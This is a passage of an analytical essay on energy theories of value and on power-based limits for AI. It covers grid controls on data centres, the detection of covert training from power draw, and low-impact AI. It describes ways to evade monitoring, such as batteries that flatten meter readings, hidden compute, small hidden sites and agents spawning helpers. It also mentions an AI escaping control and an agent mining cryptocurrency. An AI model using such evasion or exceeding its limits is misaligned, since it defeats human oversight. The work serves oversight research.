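Prices could follow energy for all goods only if energy were the only scarce input, or if all the others happened to rise and fall with it. Huettner (1976), in *Net Energy Analysis Theoretical and Methodological Considerations*, concluded that weighting things by energy gives decision makers very little useful information. He also wanted economists to learn from ecologists and energy analysts, including that nature's services have value even when plentiful.

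He was criticizing net energy analysis, which subtracts the energy needed to produce a fuel from the energy the fuel delivers. Critics called it the "Btu theory of value", a label that *The Application of Net Energy Analysis to Synthetic Fuels* describes as derisive. The United States Congress had included the method in a 1974 law on energy research. In 1977 its audit office, the GAO, asked the responsible officials to write a formal plan for resolving the method's problems and to assess fully whether it was useful for decisions at all.

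Measuring in energy does answer one question well, which is whether a fuel source yields more energy than it takes to extract. An oil shale that takes more than a tonne of oil to yield a tonne of oil is no use as a fuel source, whatever the price of oil. Mayumi (2009), in *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen*, traces this example to a 1975 article by the economist Georgescu-Roegen, who called the oil in such a shale available but not accessible. Georgescu-Roegen rejected energy as a measure of value, and his rejection carries particular weight because he had done more than almost any other economist to bring the second law of thermodynamics into economics.

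In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), Georgescu-Roegen argued that low entropy is necessary for a thing to have economic value but not sufficient, since poisonous mushrooms have low entropy but no economic value. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he attacked what he called the energetic dogma, the view that only energy is ultimately scarce, and replied that "matter matters, too". Matter disperses as tyres wear to dust, coins rub thin, and people carry food and timber far from the soil that grew them. Using an energy source also requires material equipment. Sunlight arrives thinly spread, so concentrating it enough for industry takes a large mass of collectors, and fusion needs a massive structure to contain it.

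He also distinguished a feasible recipe, which people can carry out with the inputs they have, from a viable technology, which can also maintain its own machines and the people who run them. A solar panel might return more energy than it took to make and still depend on coal-fired factories for its replacement. Choosing among processes that pass every energy test is still an economic decision. Two power stations with equal net output may differ in the workers, land and rare metals they need, and we can't work out in joules which of those is better to spare.

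His claim about matter went further than most physicists would accept. He proposed as a fourth law of thermodynamics that a system which exchanges energy but no matter with its surroundings cannot do work at a constant rate forever, because its materials scatter beyond recovery. Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist, replied in 1999 that enough usable energy could in principle recover any element, however widely dispersed. The German economist Bertram Schefold, in *Energy and Economic Theory*, accepts that people could extract almost any material from the ocean given enough energy, materials and labour, but adds that the cost could be more than an economy can bear while still reproducing itself. This is a second reason, besides the limit on memory, to cap matter as well as energy.

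Schefold also explains when prices do follow energy. If people can turn one form of energy into another with little loss, the two must sell at similar prices, just as iron in different shapes does. When the losses are large, conversion runs in only one direction and the two forms become separate goods. In the market, the energy lost in conversion is then a cost like any other.

### Hayek and Mirowski on the history of the idea

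In an essay first published in German in 1909, the sociologist Max Weber (1984) attacked two early energy theorists, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the industrialist Ernest Solvay. Ostwald judged cultures by how efficiently they used energy. Weber thought Ostwald was presenting a chemist's technical ideals as though nature had set them.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1952), in *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, made a broader case against "social energetics", which he grouped with other plans to run an economy by physical quantities without prices. He argued that something is a tool, a medicine or a fuel because of what people know about it and want from it, which physical measurement cannot detect. A waterfall in a remote valley becomes valuable to a distant city only when someone learns to send electricity over long distances, though its energy stays the same. Paul Lewis (2017), in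 *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, notes that Hayek's best-known argument against reducing social life to simpler parts was about computation, and that after 1960 he also argued that some properties, such as a market's ability to coordinate people, come from how the parts are organised.

Hayek's argument is against using energy as a measure of value, but it doesn't change the physical limits on energy. However much people know, they can't get more electricity out of a waterfall than the falling water can supply.

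In *Energy and Energetics in Economic Theory* (1988), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski remarked that many natural scientists had believed they were the first to discover that energy is the only true economic value. He called them neo-energeticists, to distinguish them from writers who borrow only metaphors and equations from physics. Some never got past a crude theory, while others tried to measure energy and put the theory into practice. Mirowski gave Georgescu-Roegen a category of his own. The repeated rediscovery is a reason to be wary of new versions of the theory, though it doesn't refute any of them.

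### Useful work and economic growth

The best evidence for the energy view concerns economic growth. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow estimated that increases in capital per worker explained only about an eighth of the rise in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. He attributed the rest to technical change, which his model did not explain. Ayres and his colleague Benjamin Warr tried to explain it in a 2005 paper, *Accounting for growth*.

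They began with the exergy in the fuels and food that the United States used each year from 1900 to 1998. For each use, such as heating, driving or lighting, they estimated how much of that exergy became useful work. The overall share rose from a few per cent in 1900 to more than a tenth by the late twentieth century. They then used labour, capital and useful work as the inputs to an equation for national output. The equation accounted for almost all American growth until the mid-1970s and matched it fairly closely after that.

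Economists have several reasons not to read this impressive fit as proof that energy drives growth. Output, capital and useful work all rose for most of the century, and series that rise together are easy to fit to one another. Growth could also drive energy use, because richer people buy more heating, lighting and travel. Energy usually makes up less than a tenth of production costs, and under standard assumptions its effect on output should be about that small, but Ayres and Warr's equation makes its effect larger than that of labour or capital. They reply that the standard assumptions fail because firms can't freely swap energy for labour or capital. Even sympathetic critics find it awkward that Ayres and Warr keep the standard kind of production equation while rejecting the theory behind it.

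Even if Ayres and Warr are right, their result supports an energy cap only as far as White's law does, because raw energy reproduced the growth record only when multiplied by the efficiency of its use.

### A kilogram of gold and a spoonful of petrol

Exergy, unlike energy, accounts for the quality of different joules, but Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy (2009) explain in *The Tenuous Use of Exergy as a Measure of Resource Value or Waste Impact* why it also fails as a measure of what a resource is worth. The calculation compares the resource with an imaginary environment that is infinitely large, in complete equilibrium, and contains every chemical the resource does. If the environment lacked one of those chemicals, even a trace of it in the resource would have infinite exergy. The Earth is not in equilibrium and cannot provide such an environment.

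A resource's exergy also doesn't depend on who holds it or what it is being used for, so a litre of oil has as much exergy spilled on a beach as in a fuel tank. In *Exergy analysis and resource accounting*, the thesis behind the paper, Gaudreau (2009) adds that the exergy formula bases a material's value on its concentration, while people value fuels mainly for how they react. He found no justified theoretical link between exergy and resource value. He also criticised emergy for moving from energy to exergy without reworking its method.

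Gold shows how far apart the numbers can be. It makes up about one atom in 2.5 billion in the Earth's crust and usually occurs as a metal, so nearly all its exergy comes from being concentrated. The least work needed to gather one mole of it from rock at 300 K is

RT ln(2.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 54,000 joules,

where R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. A mole of gold weighs 197 grams, so a kilogram takes about 270,000 joules. Eight millilitres of petrol, less than two teaspoons, contain the same amount. The petrol costs a cent or two, and the gold costs more than $100,000.

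An energy theorist could object that no real mine reaches this minimum. Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy reproduce a table of factors by which the exergy that real processes use exceeds it. The factor is 97 for concentrating iron and 422,879 for gold. That raises the exergy needed for the kilogram of gold to roughly 100 billion joules, or about 3,000 litres of petrol. That much petrol would still cost only a few thousand dollars. The rest of the gold's price comes from things like labour, equipment, the scarcity of good deposits, and the number of people who want to own gold.

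At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an agent that sold the gold for $100,000 could buy one gigawatt-hour of electricity, which is 13 million times the exergy of the gold. A cap on energy used would count that electricity as the agent used it, and the agent could not produce anything without using energy. But a cap on energy held would count the gold and the two teaspoons of petrol as equal, because joules do not measure what a good lets its holder do.

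## The case for energy limits as one safeguard among several

An energy limit can be useful even if joules are a poor measure of worth and a determined developer could get around the limit. People who take this view point out that utilities meter large power supplies and that regulators can already refuse a connection or cut one off. Large power supplies are also slow to build and hard to move, whereas a copy of an AI model can cross a border in minutes.

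Horn, who works in the electricity sector, argues in a short online post that the grid offers quick wins for AI safety because governments regulate it heavily. He puts electricity at about 25% of the cost of a data centre and says the grid already has "kill switches" and ties to national security agencies. He also thinks it helps that electricity rules rarely reach even the local newspapers. That advantage seems doubtful, since nobody checks a rule for abuse if nobody notices it, and the lack of attention may not last if data centres start to raise household bills.

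### What an energy rule for AI might require

A 2026 internet forum essay on energy infrastructure explains the middle view in more detail. It proposes using the power supply as a safeguard at four stages in the life of a large data centre.

- Disclosure. An operator applying for a large connection would state who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether it will train or run the most advanced models, and how it could shut down.
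- Conditional connection. The size of the connection, its place in the queue, or its right to uninterrupted power would depend on auditors confirming those statements. A safety or cybersecurity authority would judge the AI, because grid operators can't.
- Monitoring. The operator would report new chips, new kinds of model, changes of customer and extra backup power after the site opened.
- Emergency curtailment. Officials could cut the power in a declared emergency, using a list made in advance of which work could safely stop.

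The essay's main argument for adding energy limits to controls on chips and models is that they would fail for partly different reasons. Suppose chip controls miss one illegal project in ten and energy limits miss three in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only three projects in a hundred get past both. But if every project that evades the chip controls also evades the energy limits by running on its own generators, ten in a hundred still get through and the energy limits add nothing. The actual overlap is probably between these two cases, and may be closer to the second, since anyone able to smuggle ten thousand chips can probably also buy gas turbines.

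The essay also argues that power controls could delay an AI system trying to escape human control. Such a system would have to secure electricity, fuel, cooling and the cooperation of staff before making an irreversible move, and the extra preparation would give people more chances to notice. This works only while the system depends on a few identifiable sites.

The author acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers could generate their own power, spread the work over many small sites, move to another country, or describe AI work as ordinary cloud computing. Lobbying could leave the rules with high thresholds and trivial fines. Cutting the power could also stop a hospital's records system in the same building, and a government could use the customer lists for surveillance. The author recommends studying the options before campaigning for any of them. One suggested remedy, a safety review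 for private power plants, would close part of the off-grid gap, but inspectors would have to find the plants, because utility meters don't record power that never crosses the grid.

### Rules that already exist

Governments and utilities already set conditions on electricity for large computing sites, though none of the rules below was designed to limit what an AI system could do.

| Place | What the rule does | What it is for |
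|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The government allocates new data-centre capacity through a call for applications, with at least 200 megawatts (MW) on offer and possibly more for projects that use new forms of green energy | Planning and cleaner power |
| Ireland | New data centres must provide new renewable generation and new generation that can run on demand | Matching supply to new demand |
| European Union | Data centres with more than 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, water use and waste heat every year | Energy performance |
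| Québec | The utility Hydro-Québec has a separate rate category for blockchain computing, such as cryptocurrency mining, of 50 kW or more. It may cut that demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year | Grid reliability and cost |

Hydro-Québec's category comes closest to what an AI rule would need, because it depends on what the computers are doing. A 20 MW mining site would have to drop to 1 MW when the utility tells it to, for up to about 3% of the year. If a customer asks for a connection for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds within five years that the site is running blockchain calculations, the customer faces different connection costs. But the utility can't learn this from a billing meter, which records only how much electricity a building uses.

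Utilities can also act fast. During the February 2021 winter emergency, the Texas grid operator ERCOT ordered power cuts of up to about 20,000 MW to keep the system from failing. When Kazakhstan's grid came under strain, the state electricity provider cut off cryptocurrency miners specifically. An emergency order against an AI site would cut power in the same way, but it would first require evidence of what was running there.

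### Telling training from other work

Researchers have studied power draw as evidence of compliance because several proposed international agreements would limit the training of very large models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, while inference runs the finished model to answer requests. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), measurements such as power draw may let an inspector tell AI development from deployment. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues include energy monitoring among ten ways to catch violations. They note that economists have similarly questioned China's reported growth by comparing it with the country's energy use.

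The method works well on a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200, an AI processor, and recorded 930 five-second traces of seventeen language models and twenty-five other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four, a detector trained on the other disguises still caught at least 99% of the disguised training.

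Fitting a detector to examples of disguised training helps only if the inspector can guess the disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted the detector only to permitted work, so that it flags anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The weakness is that an operator could secretly train a model while the inspector records the permitted work. The detector can then learn to accept training and miss it without any sign of trouble.

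An inspector is unlikely to get a probe onto every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examine what a single meter on a whole building could show. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle, a regular pattern that inference lacks. The cycle's timing drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the researchers borrowed a method for tracking drifting signals from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

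In simulated data, a method for detecting AI training from power readings caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute stretches, with the false alarm rate set at 1%. It needed at least two readings a second. Of eight ways to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work between pauses defeated the method over five minutes. The best version of this disguise hid 73% of the five-minute stretches, but the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day, and the disguise required 93% more computing to train the model equally well.

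These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre and nobody has yet repeated them in a real one. Because the method detects a rhythm in power use, other work with the same rhythm would also set it off. An operator could flatten the reading without slowing the training by installing batteries that charge during each pause and discharge during each burst. To counter this, the researchers propose putting a second meter on the batteries.

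### Measuring how much computing took place

Training limits usually specify a number of operations (single additions or multiplications), so an inspector also wants to convert joules into operations. Wasil and colleagues thought this was possible in principle, but warned that coarse readings might reveal only large violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how much computation an operator could hide even if the meter were perfect.

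The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the number format, the voltage, the values being multiplied and where the chip has stored them, and the operator controls all of these. An honest operator might do the declared work expensively, so the inspector has to accept a high reading. A cheat does the declared work cheaply and spends the difference. The most the cheat can hide is

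hidden operations = [(c₁ − c₀) × N + E] / h,

where N is the number of declared operations, c₁ and c₀ are the highest and lowest energy each could plausibly cost, E is the uncertainty about fans, idle power and other overheads, and h is the lowest energy a hidden operation could cost. Suppose an operator declares 100 trillion operations, which could cost anywhere from 1 to 1.5 joules per trillion. The inspector has to allow 150 joules. The operator spends 100 and has 50 left, and if hidden work costs 0.5 joules per trillion, that pays for another 100 trillion operations. The declared work has doubled and the meter reading looks honest.

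The hidden work must also fit into the time the machine has free. Under both constraints, measurements on Nvidia A100 chips put the worst case at 1.16 times the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because simpler formats run faster. This worst case assumes that the operator can make every factor as favourable as possible at once, which may not be possible. With a schedule that used the same energy as honest work, the operator could hide at least 0.41 times the machine's full-speed capacity. If the inspector can rerun the declared work under known conditions, and has every other advantage the researchers considered, the figure falls to 0.059.

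A limit written directly in joules would avoid this translation, but the amount of computing it allowed would be unstated and would grow as chips improved.

This is one reason many proposals limit computing and treat energy as supporting evidence. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre suggests capping all the computing that goes into a model's output at 10²⁷ operations and the model's speed at 10²⁰ operations per second, with energy use reported alongside. He compares large amounts of computing to enriched uranium, because both are scarce and hard to produce. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while almost anyone can generate electricity. He accepts that these caps would become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and more efficient.

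### What would escape notice

Meters help only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a site must be to escape detection. They measure size in Nvidia H100s, an AI chip that needs about 1 kW, including its share of the rest of the server.

At 10,000 chips, or 10 MW, a site is still mostly detectable if its owner isn't hiding it. Its computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that in the United States is mostly found on commercial buildings at least nine times that size. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. At 1 MW the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 kW the whole site fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

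Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller sites. A utility can easily spot a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too. A steady 100 kW load could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses. Monitoring also requires the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators doesn't appear in the records at all. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the 10,000-chip figure rests on one analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. The two also think that if an owner is actively hiding a site, nobody can rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

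How much this matters depends on the limit. Some proposals would ban training runs above totals that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. We can use that rate to calculate the shortest time in which a site of each size could reach three of those limits.

| Site | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
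| 100 chips | 100 kW | 116 days | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 chips | 100 MW | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

Real training runs often take two or three times as long as they would at full speed. A limit of 10²⁷ operations looks enforceable for now, because breaking it within a year would take a site with tens of thousands of chips, but a limit of 10²⁴ does not, because the chips in a shipping container could exceed it in that time. The EU's 500 kW reporting threshold covers sites a twentieth the size of those that satellites reliably find, but it relies on owners to report them.

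Spreading the work across many sites makes detection harder still. A hundred containers hold as many chips as one 10 MW site, and each resembles an ordinary electricity customer. Training across separate sites is slower because the chips must exchange results over long distances, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the growing success of this kind of training as a challenge for inspectors.

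### Large developers and single agents

All of this evidence concerns organisations that train very large models. It supports the claim that controlling electricity could slow them down, or at least make them easier to monitor. A developer that needs 100 MW has to request it from a supplier or build a power station, and both take time.

This evidence gives little support to the separate claim that energy limits could bound what one deployed agent does. An agent running on eight H100s draws about 8 kW, roughly as much as an electric shower. No satellite or utility would pick that out, and a rule that begins at 500 kW would not apply to it. If the agent runs in a large data centre, its power is a tiny part of a supply that the authorities have already approved.

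Workload detectors don't close this gap, because a deployed agent is running inference, which most of these schemes permit. They might detect an agent that switched to a different kind of computing, as ROME did when it tried to mine cryptocurrency. But a chip probably draws about the same power whether the model is writing a recipe or a fraudulent email, and the power reading wouldn't include the energy that other people and machines use in response.

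Emergency curtailment would affect a single agent directly if the agent ran at one site known to officials and had no copies elsewhere. Unless the site's operators could isolate the agent's machines, officials would have to switch off everything else there too.

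## Whose energy counts: drawing the accounting boundary

A meter on a data centre counts every joule that enters the building, whichever program uses it. A cap on a single agent also needs an accounting boundary, a rule for which energy flows an auditor counts as that agent's. In 2012, users of the internet forum LessWrong identified the main difficulties in drawing this boundary.

### The 100 kWh question

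In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) asked the forum for suggestions on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. An Oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Several commenters worried about what it might do to find its answers. The user grouchymusicologist pictured it turning the planet into computing hardware. James_Miller wondered whether asking it for the sum of 1 and 1 might lead it to use all the resources it could get to search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic.

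A commenter called novalis suggested writing a limit into the question: "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total), answer the following question". That is 360 million joules, enough to run a server with eight H100 chips for about half a day. The commenter could not think of any really dangerous ways around the limit, but expected to have missed some.

Another commenter, saturn, replied that energy is never created or destroyed and tends to spread out through its surroundings, so what counts as "consumed" depends on where one draws the boundary. Drawing it properly might be as hard as making an AI friendly in general. novalis asked whether the vagueness would really let the AI do anything it liked, or whether the AI would decline to act on a word it didn't understand. Perhaps a measure of entropy would work better.

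Changing the unit doesn't help because, as far as saturn knew, every simple rule either leaves trivial loopholes or holds the AI responsible for much of the energy or entropy in its future light cone. The light cone is every place and time that a signal from the AI could reach without travelling faster than light. The total would be enormous and would have little to do with how much harm the AI could do.

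As examples of the loopholes, Armstrong said an AI could use 100 kWh to reorganise a lot of the world, or to create a new entity that would do the work and bring back the answer. When novalis replied that the word "total" already covered this, Armstrong said the limit was still not well defined, because any action, however tiny, eventually influences the world by more than 100 kWh, and no clear line separates that influence from deliberate manipulation.

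Each of them is right about one reading of "total". If it means the energy the AI's own hardware uses, the helper's energy doesn't count toward the limit. If it means all the energy that flows differently because of the AI, then any answer breaks the limit, since the person who reads it may drive home by a different road.

A commenter called lessdazed raised a separate problem. Checking that the AI kept to the limit takes energy, and so does checking the check. In a good reply, novalis pointed out that for many searches anyone can calculate the maximum energy use in advance. A search through a million possibilities at one joule each uses at most a million joules.

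The proposal also left enforcement to the AI, since the limit was part of the question. But a cap needs a meter that the agent doesn't operate. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites research in which language models often exceeded tight limits on the length of their output.

### Four caps and five agents

The four kinds of energy cap limit electricity drawn, usable energy held, usable energy dissipated inside a boundary, or energy whose release the agent causes. Suppose each cap is set at 100 kWh a day and five agents each work for one day. Each agent runs on a server in its own room, where fans and lamps add 30% to the server's consumption. The table gives invented but plausible figures in kWh.

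| What the agent does | Drawn | Held | Dissipated in the room | Release caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on a hard mathematical proof | 90 | 0 | 117 | 90 |
| Starts a helper program in another data centre | 5 | 0 | 6.5 | 1,005 |
| Looks after a hospital's backup battery | 10 | 500 | 13 | 10 |
| Runs a large school's heating on a cold day | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 2,001 |
| Empties a pension fund with forged emails | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |

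The cap on electricity drawn is the easiest to enforce, because a probe on one cable can measure it. All five agents pass it. If the proof needed 110 kWh, the cap would forbid it, even though the proof harms nobody. The agent could also get round the cap by sending the calculation to somebody else's machine, as the second agent does.

A cap on energy held would stop an agent from building up a stockpile. It would also forbid the agent from looking after the hospital's battery or driving a car, since a 50-litre tank of petrol holds more than 400 kWh. But, as in the Bit Universe, it would not limit energy that the agent uses as soon as it arrives, such as the 70,000 kWh that an 8 kW server draws in a year.

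A cap on energy dissipated inside a boundary is harder to dodge with private batteries or solar panels, because it counts what happens to the energy wherever it came from. Its weakness is energy that leaves the boundary as work. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, set out the full balance:

energy consumed = heat released + change in internal energy + work exported + energy stored.

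Suppose an agent takes in 100 kWh. It turns 60 into heat, uses 30 to pump water into a reservoir outside the boundary, and stores 10 in a battery. Only the 60 kWh of heat counts toward the cap, although the agent could use the water to drive a turbine next week. Widening the boundary to include the reservoir would also count energy that other people use. Even if the boundary were a small room, the agent could not work out a proof within the cap, because the cap would include energy used by fans that the agent may not control.

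Only the cap on energy released stops the helper. It also stops the school's heating, although a caretaker would have switched that on anyway. To allow for this, an auditor would have to estimate how much energy the school would have used without the agent, which no meter measures. The cap also misses harm caused by switching things off, such as cutting the power to a hospital, because that reduces the energy released. There is also no natural point at which to stop counting the energy released by a single small act, since a match can burn down a forest.

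An auditor who applied all four caps at once would stop every agent except the thief.

### Helpers on the same system

The operator can partly solve the helper problem when the helpers run on a system it meters. The operator can require that an agent's own use plus the budgets it gives its helpers not exceed the budget the agent received. An agent with 100 kWh could keep 40 and give its two helpers 35 and 25. The first helper could divide its 35 among helpers of its own, but no more than that. The total stays at or below 100 kWh however many layers there are.

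Ye and Tan build this rule into a formal contract for AI agents and report no violations in their tests of delegation. Their contracts limit tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), calls to outside services, time and money. An operator could add a limit on joules. To show why such contracts are needed, they describe a research system from late 2025 in which two of the four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, until a $47,000 bill arrived. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves a similar limit that holds however often the agents retry, because each retry draws on the same budget. The operator can check the planned budgets before any model runs.

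The rule can still fail on a real network. Suppose an agent gives a helper 25 kWh, hears nothing, assumes the helper has crashed, and gives the same 25 kWh to a replacement. If the first helper was only slow, both use their 25 kWh and the total reaches 125. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) prevents this with credits held in escrow that can have only one holder at a time. In the paper's tests, the total stayed within the budget through crashes, repeated messages and late replies.

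This accounting covers only helpers that the system can detect. It includes no budget for a person the agent hires by email or a machine the agent gets someone to build.

### Bits learned and bits of control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures for comparing how efficiently intelligent systems use energy. They were not designing a cap, but they faced the boundary problem in a form simple enough to prove results about.

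One is the number of bits an agent learns about its environment for each joule it uses. Suppose a robot is in one of eight equally likely mazes. Naming the maze takes three yes-or-no answers, so there are three bits to learn. A robot that explores until its memory identifies the maze, using 6 joules, has learned half a bit per joule. One that already knew the maze learns nothing, however far it walks. In the paper's notation the bits learned are

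I(W after; Z | W before),

where W is the agent's internal state and Z is the fact about the environment, here which maze it is. The expression stands for how much the new state reveals about Z beyond what the old state already revealed. Takahashi and Hayashi call this acquired epiplexity. The number depends on the set of possibilities that the tester chose. With sixteen possible mazes, the robot would have learned four bits.

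Their other measure is empowerment per joule. Empowerment is the number of bits by which an agent's actions can determine what its sensors register later. A robot that can reliably reach any of 16 squares within ten seconds has an empowerment of four bits, since 2⁴ = 16. If each trip takes 5 joules, it gets 0.8 bits per joule. But if the robot also uses 10 watts to stay switched on, that adds 100 joules over the ten seconds, and the figure drops to 0.04. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting a robot's total energy and stating the idle part separately, because counting only the energy used above idle can make control seem to need almost no energy.

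Empowerment is closer than electricity to what a safety cap should limit, because it describes what the agent can bring about. But it only counts outcomes, so a choice between two wallpapers is worth one bit, the same as a choice between opening a dam and keeping it shut.

### The ceiling, and how blank memory removes it

For learning, Takahashi and Hayashi derive a ceiling in three steps. An agent cannot learn more about its environment than it learns about the data it receives from it. An existing result in thermodynamics limits what it can learn about the data:

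bits learned ≤ (ΔS + Q/T) / (k ln 2),

where ΔS is the rise in the entropy of the agent's own memory, Q is the heat it releases, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Finally, suppose that the agent works in a closed cycle, reusing the same memory, so that its entropy is the same at the end of each round as at the start. Then ΔS is zero, and the most it can learn per joule of heat is 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 K.

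Landauer's limit sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, so it also limits how many bits an agent can erase while releasing a given amount of heat. An agent with a full memory has to overwrite an old bit to store a new one. If it turned 100 kWh into heat, it could therefore learn at most about 10²⁹ bits.

Real systems are far below that ceiling. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models of different sizes, trained on the same text. Nobody can list the possible worlds that the text might have come from, so they measure how much better the larger model compresses a test text of a billion tokens. It saves about 450 million bits and took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules to train, which comes to about 0.1 bits per joule, some 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The figure would double with a test text twice as long, so it is useful only for comparing systems on the same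 test.

In their Proposition 1, Takahashi and Hayashi show that even this remote ceiling disappears if blank memory can come from outside the boundary without being counted. Suppose an agent is to learn a four-bit string, 1011, and all sixteen possible strings were equally likely. The agent receives a blank register, 0000. For each position, a logic gate flips the register's bit if the corresponding bit of the string is 1. The register now contains 1011, and the agent has learned four bits.

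The gates erase nothing, since running them a second time would turn 1011 back into 0000. They are reversible steps of the kind Bennett described, so the agent can make the heat as small as it likes by running them slowly enough. If the four gates together release 10⁻²¹ joules, the agent has learned 4 × 10²¹ bits per joule, more than ten times the ceiling. A tenth of the heat would give ten times as many bits per joule.

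The missing energy is the energy used to erase the register. To learn another four bits, the agent needs another blank register, and somebody has to use at least 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules to erase it. An auditor who adds that amount gets 3.2 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, just under the ceiling. Takahashi and Hayashi also point out that reducing the heat towards zero takes unlimited time, so they want bits per second reported alongside bits per joule.

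An agent under a 100 kWh cap gains almost nothing if blank memory is left out of the accounts, because erasing a terabyte takes at least 23 billionths of a joule. Such an omission matters much more when the thing that crosses the boundary took a lot of energy to prepare. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training the larger of their two small models took 7.3 billion joules, or about 2,000 kWh. An agent that downloads such a model benefits from about twenty times the energy its cap allows, but only the energy used for the download counts against the cap.

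### Could a trading agent have a closed boundary?

Takahashi and Hayashi propose closing the boundary, so that the account must include the energy used to prepare and maintain everything that enters in an ordered state. Comparisons with the ceiling then apply only to repeated operation with reusable memory. Their checklist for reports covers which energy flows the figure includes, what the agent stored or exported, how much energy "doing nothing" would have used, and how long the run lasted. Where energy use is unclear, they recommend measuring the total at the widest practical boundary and then breaking it down, including a share of the training energy and, optionally, of the manufacturing energy.

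A sealed Oracle could come close to this. Its owners would give it a charged 100 kWh battery, a fixed amount of memory and no network connection, and would count the energy used to prepare the memory. The limit would then be physical, and nobody would need to define "consumed". In the LessWrong exchange, novalis similarly suggested that many questions need only computing power and access to more or less unchanging sources.

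An agent is no longer a sealed system once it buys something. An auditor would then have to know how much energy went into the purchase, and into everything the seller bought to supply it. The best available figures are industry averages like Costanza and Herendeen's, so an agent could use more energy than the audit counted by choosing sellers that use more than the average. The auditor would also face the dispute over whether to count households' food and heating.

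The energy used to produce information is harder to allocate, because one copy can serve any number of buyers. If 10,000 agents download the model that took 2,000 kWh to train, the auditor could assign 0.2 kWh to each agent or all 2,000 kWh to the first. Both methods are consistent with physics, but under a cap of 100 kWh the first agent could download the model only if the energy were split equally. A trading agent also doesn't work in closed cycles, because it keeps what it learns and the world it trades with never returns to its earlier state. An auditor could therefore only approximate a closed boundary for it, using conventions about prices and shares.

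Closing the boundary also limits only the energy that goes in. The sealed Oracle would use no more than its 100 kWh, but its answer could still persuade its reader to do something terrible.

### Measuring the difference from doing nothing

Three years after the exchange about the Oracle, its host published a different approach. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the goal

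U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. The value of u has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, and R has none, so that a large impact is never worth its price.

To define R, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is on with one in which it was never switched on. They suppose that the signal that starts the AI has a tiny chance of failing, so both worlds are possible. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts.

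As an example using a single fact, suppose the Shanghai index has a 50% chance of ending the year higher if the AI stays off. If the AI does its task modestly, the chance becomes 50.1%, and if it takes over the exchange, the chance becomes 99%. R is then 0.001 for the modest plan and 0.49 for the takeover. If u is at most 1 and μ is 100, the modest plan scores at most 0.9 and the takeover at most −48.

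This measure sorts the five agents far better than joules do. If the pension fund's balance is one of the facts it tracks, the theft incurs a penalty because the forged emails change that balance. The agent running the school's heating incurs no penalty, because the heating would have come on anyway. The helper's effects on the world count, wherever its electricity comes from.

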